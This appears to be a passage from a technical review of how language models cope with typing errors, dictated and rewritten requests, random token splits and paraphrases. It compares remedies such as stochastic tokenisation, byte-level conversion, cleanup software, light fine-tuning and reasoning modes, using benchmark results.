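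A model with 50 million parameters did about as well on standard benchmarks after this training as after ordinary training. It was also more consistent when the researchers split the same prompt into tokens in different ways. Given six splits of "The chef sighed and put the", it continued with "dish on the table" five times, while the ordinary model gave a different continuation each time. Sims and colleagues left robustness to spelling mistakes for future work.

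Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested larger models, though they too varied the token splits and not the spelling. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA on word puzzles, such as which of four words contains the most "b"s. With ordinary training, the model scored 94.0% on normal splits and about 64% on random ones. With StochasTok at a higher rate of splitting, it scored 94.8% on normal splits and 94.3% on random ones.

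A worst-case search for harmful splits cut the ordinary model's accuracy to 6.1%. The best of the researchers' methods, which chooses more evenly among the possible splits, kept accuracy at 69.6%. The attacker must control the tokeniser, which someone typing into a chatbot normally can't do.

### How much harm comes from the splits alone

Another experiment by Steger and colleagues helps to show how much changing the tokeniser could achieve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary multiple-choice questions with every letter intact but the words split into tokens at random. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 7.4 points on six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, it fell from 54.8% to 50.2%, a loss of 8% of the clean score.

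When Pagnoni and colleagues dropped 10% of the characters, the same model lost 29% of its clean HellaSwag score. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and scoring, and Steger and colleagues left the answer options intact. Still, it suggests that broken tokens cause only part of the damage from dropped letters, and that the rest would remain even if a model handled every split perfectly.

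### Converting an existing model

Random splitting is fairly easy to add to an already trained model. Sims and colleagues added it by training GPT-2 for another 7,000 steps, and Steger and colleagues needed only LoRA. Training takes slightly longer because the text contains more tokens, but afterwards the model can use its normal tokeniser and answer as fast as before.

Converting an existing model to bytes is harder. Pagnoni and colleagues copied the main layers of Llama 3.1 8B into BLT and trained the converted model on 220 billion tokens. It was less accurate than the original Llama, falling from 66.3% to 63.7% on the broad exam MMLU, from 80.7% to 76.1% on clean HellaSwag and from 83.4% to 66.6% on a set of easy science questions.

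Later conversions kept more of the original model's ability. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to read bytes. They first trained the byte-level version to reproduce the original's behaviour, then trained all its parts together. This took 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget. Bolmo stayed competitive with the original on standard benchmarks and was much better at character-level tasks. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) similarly trains an H-Net-style model to imitate a token-based one.

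Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report the largest conversion covered here, that of Qwen3.8-27B, in *One Byte, One Token*. They cut the model's vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, left its other weights as they were and continued training, without grouping bytes into patches. Training took about 1,430 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, and generating some of the training text took at least 760 more.

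Accuracy on clean text did not detectably change on MATH-500, HumanEval+, MMLU-Pro or GSM8K without extended reasoning. It fell by 4 to 6 points on a Chinese exam, on instruction-following and on GSM8K with extended reasoning. The model's CUTE score rose from 75.2% to 84.0%, but it became less accurate about how Chinese characters are pronounced. It also repeated phrases in 46% of a sample of its answers.

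If 14% of prompts contain typos, as estimated for health searches, a defence that lowers accuracy on clean prompts by 4 points would have to raise it by about 25 points on prompts with typos to keep overall accuracy the same. GPT-5.2 lost less than 6 points on GSM8K even with the heaviest typos, so on a similar task there would be too little lost accuracy for a defence to recover 25 points.

The converted Qwen model was also slower than the original. It generated about a quarter as many Chinese characters per second and took 6.5 times as long to process a 64,000-byte prompt. Predicting several bytes at once could recover some of the speed, but the extra component this requires did not fit on a single processor with 48 gigabytes of memory.

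BLT's patches avoid most of this extra computation. With an average of 8 bytes per patch, they could cut the computation for each answer by nearly half compared with Llama 3's tokens. Larger patches can reduce accuracy, though. A version that started patches at spaces, averaging 6 bytes, scored 2 points below the matched Llama model on clean benchmarks. Pagnoni and colleagues also warn that BLT may still run more slowly, despite needing fewer arithmetic operations, because existing software is designed for token-based models.

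According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all leading language models still used tokens made of words or parts of words as of December 2025. They suggest that byte-level models are not widely used because developers usually train them from scratch and can't keep up with improvements to token-based models. Byte-level models could become more common if converting token-based models to read bytes took less compute.

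### Why synonyms and paraphrases are different

If someone replaces "dull" with "boring", both words are correctly spelled and common enough to have their own tokens, so dividing the text differently doesn't help. Reading bytes doesn't help either, because the two words have no letters in common. Any model has to learn from their use in other texts that they mean much the same. A paraphrase such as "Does this review express a positive or a negative opinion?" also consists of familiar words, so splitting it differently doesn't help there either.

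Tao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they damaged text at the word level, for example by dropping words, models with very different designs lost performance at nearly the same rate. The models differed more when they damaged individual characters. This is only indirect evidence, because dropping a word is not the same as replacing it with a synonym.

When CUTE asked which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, BLT was right 90.5% of the time and the matched Llama model 65%. The wrong option could be a word with similar spelling, such as "acre" when the question was about "are" and the right answer was "seem", so the task partly tests whether a model confuses spelling with meaning. The result doesn't show that BLT would give the same answer after a synonym replaced a word in the question.

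## Cleanup software, light fine-tuning and reasoning time tested on typed and spoken input

Converting a model to read bytes takes a large training run, so most developers will look for remedies that need less training. Hu and colleagues tested three on the same set of altered questions: software that tidies the request, light fine-tuning, and letting the model reason before it answers. They included dictated requests as well as typed ones because many people now speak to chatbots and coding tools through transcription software.

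Their program alters questions in 17 ways. Six imitate typing errors and never change numbers, while the other 11 imitate speech or the software that edits it. The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks: three sets of school maths problems, the programming tasks in HumanEval, and two multiple-choice tests. They used up to 200 questions from each benchmark and repeated everything with five random seeds, which produced about 550,000 scored answers. They compared each model's answer to an altered question with its answer to the clean version, so that differences in difficulty between questions would not be mistaken for effects of the alterations.

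### Answers that change when the question does not

In one control, Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice, with the model set to pick its most likely word each time, and 7.5% of the answers still switched between right and wrong.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's internal numbers with few digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of requests processed together. If two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B received a fixed prompt in a batch of eight identical copies, its reply first differed at token 58 from its reply to the same prompt run alone. The replies in batches of 32 and 128 happened to match the one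 from the prompt run alone.

Most of these switches cancel out in an average, but not all. In a single run of 200 questions, 7.5% is 15 answers. If each is as likely to improve as to get worse, the score will typically move by about 2 points and occasionally by 4. A defence that gains 2 points in one such run may therefore have had no effect, and quite a few of the gains claimed for prompt rewriting and repair are of that size. Hu and colleagues' averages are more reliable because each combines 25 runs per benchmark, which reduces the margin to somewhat under a point.

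The noise varies a good deal between set-ups. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reran four model configurations on 6,596 wordings of GSM8K problems and found that 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports much more variation in a small reasoning model, whose accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Storing the numbers with twice as many bits removed nearly all the variation. Long replies give two runs more places to diverge, so tests of reasoning models need repeated runs more than most tests do.

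### What typing errors and speech cost

These are the losses for typing errors, averaged over the five models and six benchmarks and expressed relative to accuracy on the clean question:

| Typing error | Example | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letter | pazer | 5.9% |
| Neighbouring key | paoer | 5.0% |
| Two letters swapped | sehets | 2.8% |
| Extra neighbouring letter | pasd | 2.1% |
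| Letter doubled | papper | 1.4% |
| Space missed | aweek | 0.9% |

This order differs from the one in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tests, where swaps hurt all four open models on GSM8K more than neighbouring-key typos did. Their swaps could also change numbers, which probably explains the difference.

Accuracy stayed level until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell. With an error in every word, it was 30 to 40 points lower on GSM8K. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of 50%, because a reader can work out a word with one wrong letter but often can't work out a word with three.

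Spoken wording lowered accuracy more, by 7.4% for casual speech and by 4.1% for speech in the style of a prepared talk. Qwen2.5-7B created the spoken versions by rewriting each written question as a person might say it. A casual version might begin "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper". The test used no real recordings, so these figures leave out most speech-recognition errors.

Hu and colleagues report an average loss of 9.7% for speech and 3.0% for typing, but this comparison overstates typing's advantage because four of their six spoken conditions are transcripts that software had edited, and one of those, compression, lost 24.1%. On GSM8K, speech lost an average of 6.6 points more than typing, or about 3 points more without the compressed version. The multiple-choice tests showed no clear difference.

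To see how casual speech led to wrong answers, the researchers read 20 of Llama 3.1 8B's incorrect replies to spoken versions of GSM8K problems that it had solved in written form. None contained an arithmetic slip. In 11, the model had attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. In one problem, a DVD lasts for 1,000 plays, and the question is how many plays remain in two DVDs already played 356 and 135 times. The model calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 from the written version. The spoken version gave the limit in a long run-on sentence, and the model applied it to both DVDs combined, calculating 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509. In five more replies, the model lost track of the final question. The rewriting itself caused three of the 20 failures by changing the problem.

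Memorised solutions explain little of the loss. The spoken conditions lowered scores by an average of 9.0 points on GSM8K, 8.8 on a version with new names and numbers, and 7.1 on newly written problems in the same style.

### How many of the original tokens survive

Hu and colleagues looked for one measure that would predict the harm from all these changes. An alteration can destroy tokens that were in the clean question, and it can add tokens that were not. They measured the two separately. Here is how it works for a short review, with made-up splits:

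| Version | Tokens | Original tokens that survive | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot was dull | The + plot + was + dull | | |
| The plot was dlul | The + plot + was + dl + ul | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| The plot was um dull | The + plot + was + um + dull | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| The plot bored me | The + plot + bored + me | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Across 18 kinds of alteration, the correlation between the share of original tokens that survived and the change in accuracy was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For added tokens, it was only −0.28. Compression kept 52% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy by an average of 15.3 points, while replacing words with sound-alikes kept 99% and had no measurable effect on accuracy. Excluding compression, the most extreme case, raised the correlation for surviving tokens slightly, to 0.82.

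A correlation of 0.79 accounts for about 62% of the variation, so there are exceptions. Adding "um" and "you know" kept about 95% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and moving the question in front of the facts kept 96% but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Doubled letters ("papper") did much less harm than replaced letters ("paoer"), although both break the word's token, presumably because doubling a letter keeps all the original ones.

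The measure also counts every token equally, though some matter more than others. Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the swaps were in the part needed for the solution, and by 2.5 points when they were in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant part. A good paraphrase may also replace most of the tokens without making the problem harder. Token survival is therefore better as a rough guide to which kinds of input will cause trouble than as an explanation of any single failure.

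### Removing fillers and rewriting the request

Deleting fillers from the casual transcript did not reduce the loss, which was 4.6 points before and 4.8 after. Hu and colleagues conclude that casual speech has several faults, any of which is enough to cause errors. The deletion was also crude, as it followed fixed rules and left run-on sentences with stray commas, such as "if Miguel, uses two pads of paper, every week".

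Some dictation tools also have a language model rewrite the request before sending it. The researchers imitated two styles of rewriting. One tightens the wording but keeps the facts in order and the question at the end. The other compresses everything into a short textbook question and may change the order.

Their headline figures compare the rewritten request with the original written question, so they include the harm that the casual speech had already done. Dividing by the result for the unedited transcript isolates what the software added. The last column repeats this using only questions that a language model judged to be unchanged in meaning:

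| Version of the request | Compared with the written question | Compared with the unedited transcript | The same, meaning judged unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual transcript, unedited | −7.4% | | |
| Fillers deleted | −7.6% | −0.2% | +0.3% |
| Tightened by Qwen2.5 7B | −7.0% | +0.4% | +1.6% |
| Tightened by Llama 3.1 8B | −8.1% | −0.8% | +0.6% |
| Compressed by Qwen2.5 7B | −24.1% | −18.0% | −8.5% |

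Tightening the wording made almost no difference. According to the paper's appendix, it recovered a quarter to a half of the loss, but the main results don't support this. Compression was clearly harmful, and about half of the harm came from rewrites that no longer asked the same thing. The judge approved only 73% of the compressed questions, compared with 89% of the casual transcripts. The last column is approximate because the judge was the same small model that wrote these versions, and a different set of questions passed in each row.

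Hu and colleagues advise makers of dictation tools not to restructure what the user said, and call the rewriting layer the largest source of harm they measured. They have good evidence that compression is harmful, but their results show lighter editing to be more unhelpful than harmful, and those results come from rewriters with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A commercial tool with a stronger model might do better, as ChatGPT-3.5 did when it repaired exam questions for a weaker model. Rewriting can also do harm with typed text. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B correct misspelled passages before answering yes-or-no questions about them, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model had rewritten content that the questions depended on.

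### Light fine-tuning on the model's own answers

Hu and colleagues next tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B to handle altered questions. They collected the model's correct answers to the clean questions, then used LoRA to train it to give the same answers to the altered versions. The training data came from one random seed and the test data from the others. They tried a strong setting, with larger added matrices and a higher learning rate, and a gentle one, with a single pass through the data, but they do not report the exact matrix sizes or learning rates.

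| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | Casual speech | Prepared speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Strong setting | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Gentle setting | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Gentle setting, internal values matched to the clean question | 60.2% | 56.5% | 58.2% |

The strong setting closed the gap between written and casual requests mostly by lowering the written score, which fell 2.9 points while the casual speech score rose 1.1. It would therefore raise the average score only if more than about 70% of requests were casually dictated. The gentle setting lowered all three scores a little. Adding a penalty for attending to fillers did not help either.

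The paper's claim that light training cannot remove the harm is broader than this experiment supports. The experiment covers one model and a handful of settings and spoken styles, with no separate results for typing errors. Training on altered copies has worked better elsewhere, as with the voice-assistant requests that Qiang and colleagues used, where the model had a narrow task to learn. Here the model was trained on answers it could already produce, for tasks it already knew, so it had little to gain except tolerance of the unusual phrasing.

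### Reasoning before the answer

Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before the final answer. Hu and colleagues ran it with the mode off and on, using the same 164 GSM8K problems. The accuracies here follow from the losses they report:

| Question | Thinking off | Thinking on | PDR, off | PDR, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.7% | 88.4% | | |
| Random wrong letters | 71.4% | about 88% | 0.09 | about 0 |
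| Neighbouring keys | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Fillers added | 76.4% | 87.2% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Casual speech | 72.3% | 82.9% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Prepared speech | 74.4% | 84.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compressed speech | 51.7% | 54.9% | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Thinking recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to typing errors but little of the accuracy lost to speech. It raised accuracy in every row, including the compressed one, though the paper calls that result worse because the gap from the clean score grew. With 164 problems, rerunning the test can change a score by 2 points or more by chance, so the small changes for speech could be noise. The recovery from wrong letters was about 12 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

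Hu and colleagues suggest that thinking repairs changes that leave the original tokens in place. That fits the results for fillers but not for wrong letters, which do break tokens. A simpler explanation is that a model with time to think can work out "pazer" from the rest of the sentence but cannot restore a fact that a rewrite has dropped. The judge's figures fit this explanation. It found a changed meaning in 27% of compressed questions, 11% of casual ones and 6% of prepared ones, and the losses that remained with thinking on were 33.5, 5.5 and 4.3 points respectively. The match is only suggestive because the percentages cover all six benchmarks.

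### Reasoning models that still fail

GPT-5.4 gave a very different result: in Zhu and colleagues' tests, typos cost it more with high reasoning than with reasoning off. These are the changes from clean accuracy by task, in points, on 100 questions of each kind:

| Questions | Neighbouring keys, off | Neighbouring keys, high | Swaps, off | Swaps, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, about a passage (BoolQ) | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
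| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| Choosing an ending (HellaSwag) | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |
| Average | −9.3 | −14.7 | −5.0 | −8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the damage worse by carrying an early misreading through more steps, but the evidence is thin. The averages for neighbouring-key typos differ by 5.4 points, which is about what chance could produce with 400 answers per average, and reasoning helped on PIQA. Still, high reasoning effort did not protect GPT-5.4 the way thinking protected Qwen3-8B. Typos in numbers probably contributed to the loss on GSM8K but can hardly explain the loss on HellaSwag.

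Asking an older model, GPT-4o, to reason step by step gave a more favourable result in the same paper. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42% to 90% on clean problems, from 50% to 86% with neighbouring-key errors and from 40% to 70% with swaps. Even with reasoning, accuracy was 20 points lower on problems with swaps than on clean ones.

The best evidence on paraphrases comes from an earlier paper by Faghih's group, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, and two automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of a sample. On GSM8K, rewording lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6.3 points with thinking off and 4.8 points with it on. Turning thinking on reduced the loss in five of the six sizes of Qwen3 and increased it in the smallest.

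Thinking raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B got right in every wording from 62.3% to 72.8%, but raised its accuracy on the original wording by less than 3 points.

The group's later paper repeats the comparison on more kinds of task. The table gives averages over the six sizes of Qwen3, with thinking off and then on:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|
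| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 39.5%, 54.0% | 13.7%, 23.9% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 89.6%, 92.9% | 70.5%, 78.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 84.4%, 93.7% | 65.7%, 77.2% |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 70.6%, 74.9% | 51.4%, 55.2% |
| Broad exam (MMLU) | 70.1%, 67.1% | 51.6%, 40.6% |

MMLU is the exception. Thinking lowered the share of questions answered correctly in every wording for all six model sizes, by 23 points for the largest. Faghih and colleagues do not establish why, but occasional failures unrelated to the wording, such as replies that ended without a readable answer, could be enough to cause the drop. Each question had about seven wordings, so if 3% of replies failed at random, the chance of getting all seven right would fall by about a fifth, from 51.6% to roughly 42%. Accuracy fell by only 3 points, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone would miss most of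 the change.

Random variation between reruns doesn't fully explain these results. In a separate test with some randomness in the replies, answers to two different wordings disagreed more often than two answers to the same wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It derives how much the input can change before a model's output changes by more than a set amount. This limit rises with the number of reasoning steps, but even endless reasoning would not cancel the effect of the input change. The proof covers the size of the output change and does not predict how many answers will be wrong, so it can't settle the conflicting results for Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4.

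### The extra tokens

Reasoning did not lower clean accuracy in most of these tests, so its main drawbacks are extra computation and delay. Hu and colleagues do not report how many tokens Qwen3-8B could use for thinking. In their main tests, which capped replies at 256 to 512 tokens, they had to switch thinking off because it used up the limit before the model reached an answer.

Altered questions can raise the cost further. *MSCR* (2025), which tests models on maths problems with some words replaced, found that most altered problems drew longer replies than the originals. For some models, the average length nearly doubled or more than doubled. Some individual replies were 4 to 10 times the original length, and with some reasoning models more than 10 times. The Gemma 2 models' replies hardly changed in length. A service that relies on reasoning to handle odd wording therefore has to budget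 for the worst-worded requests. If it caps the length of replies, those requests are the most likely to end without an answer.

Using the extra tokens to reword the question is less promising. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of a factual question and then answer it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but mostly because they declined fewer questions. Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% of the questions, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%.
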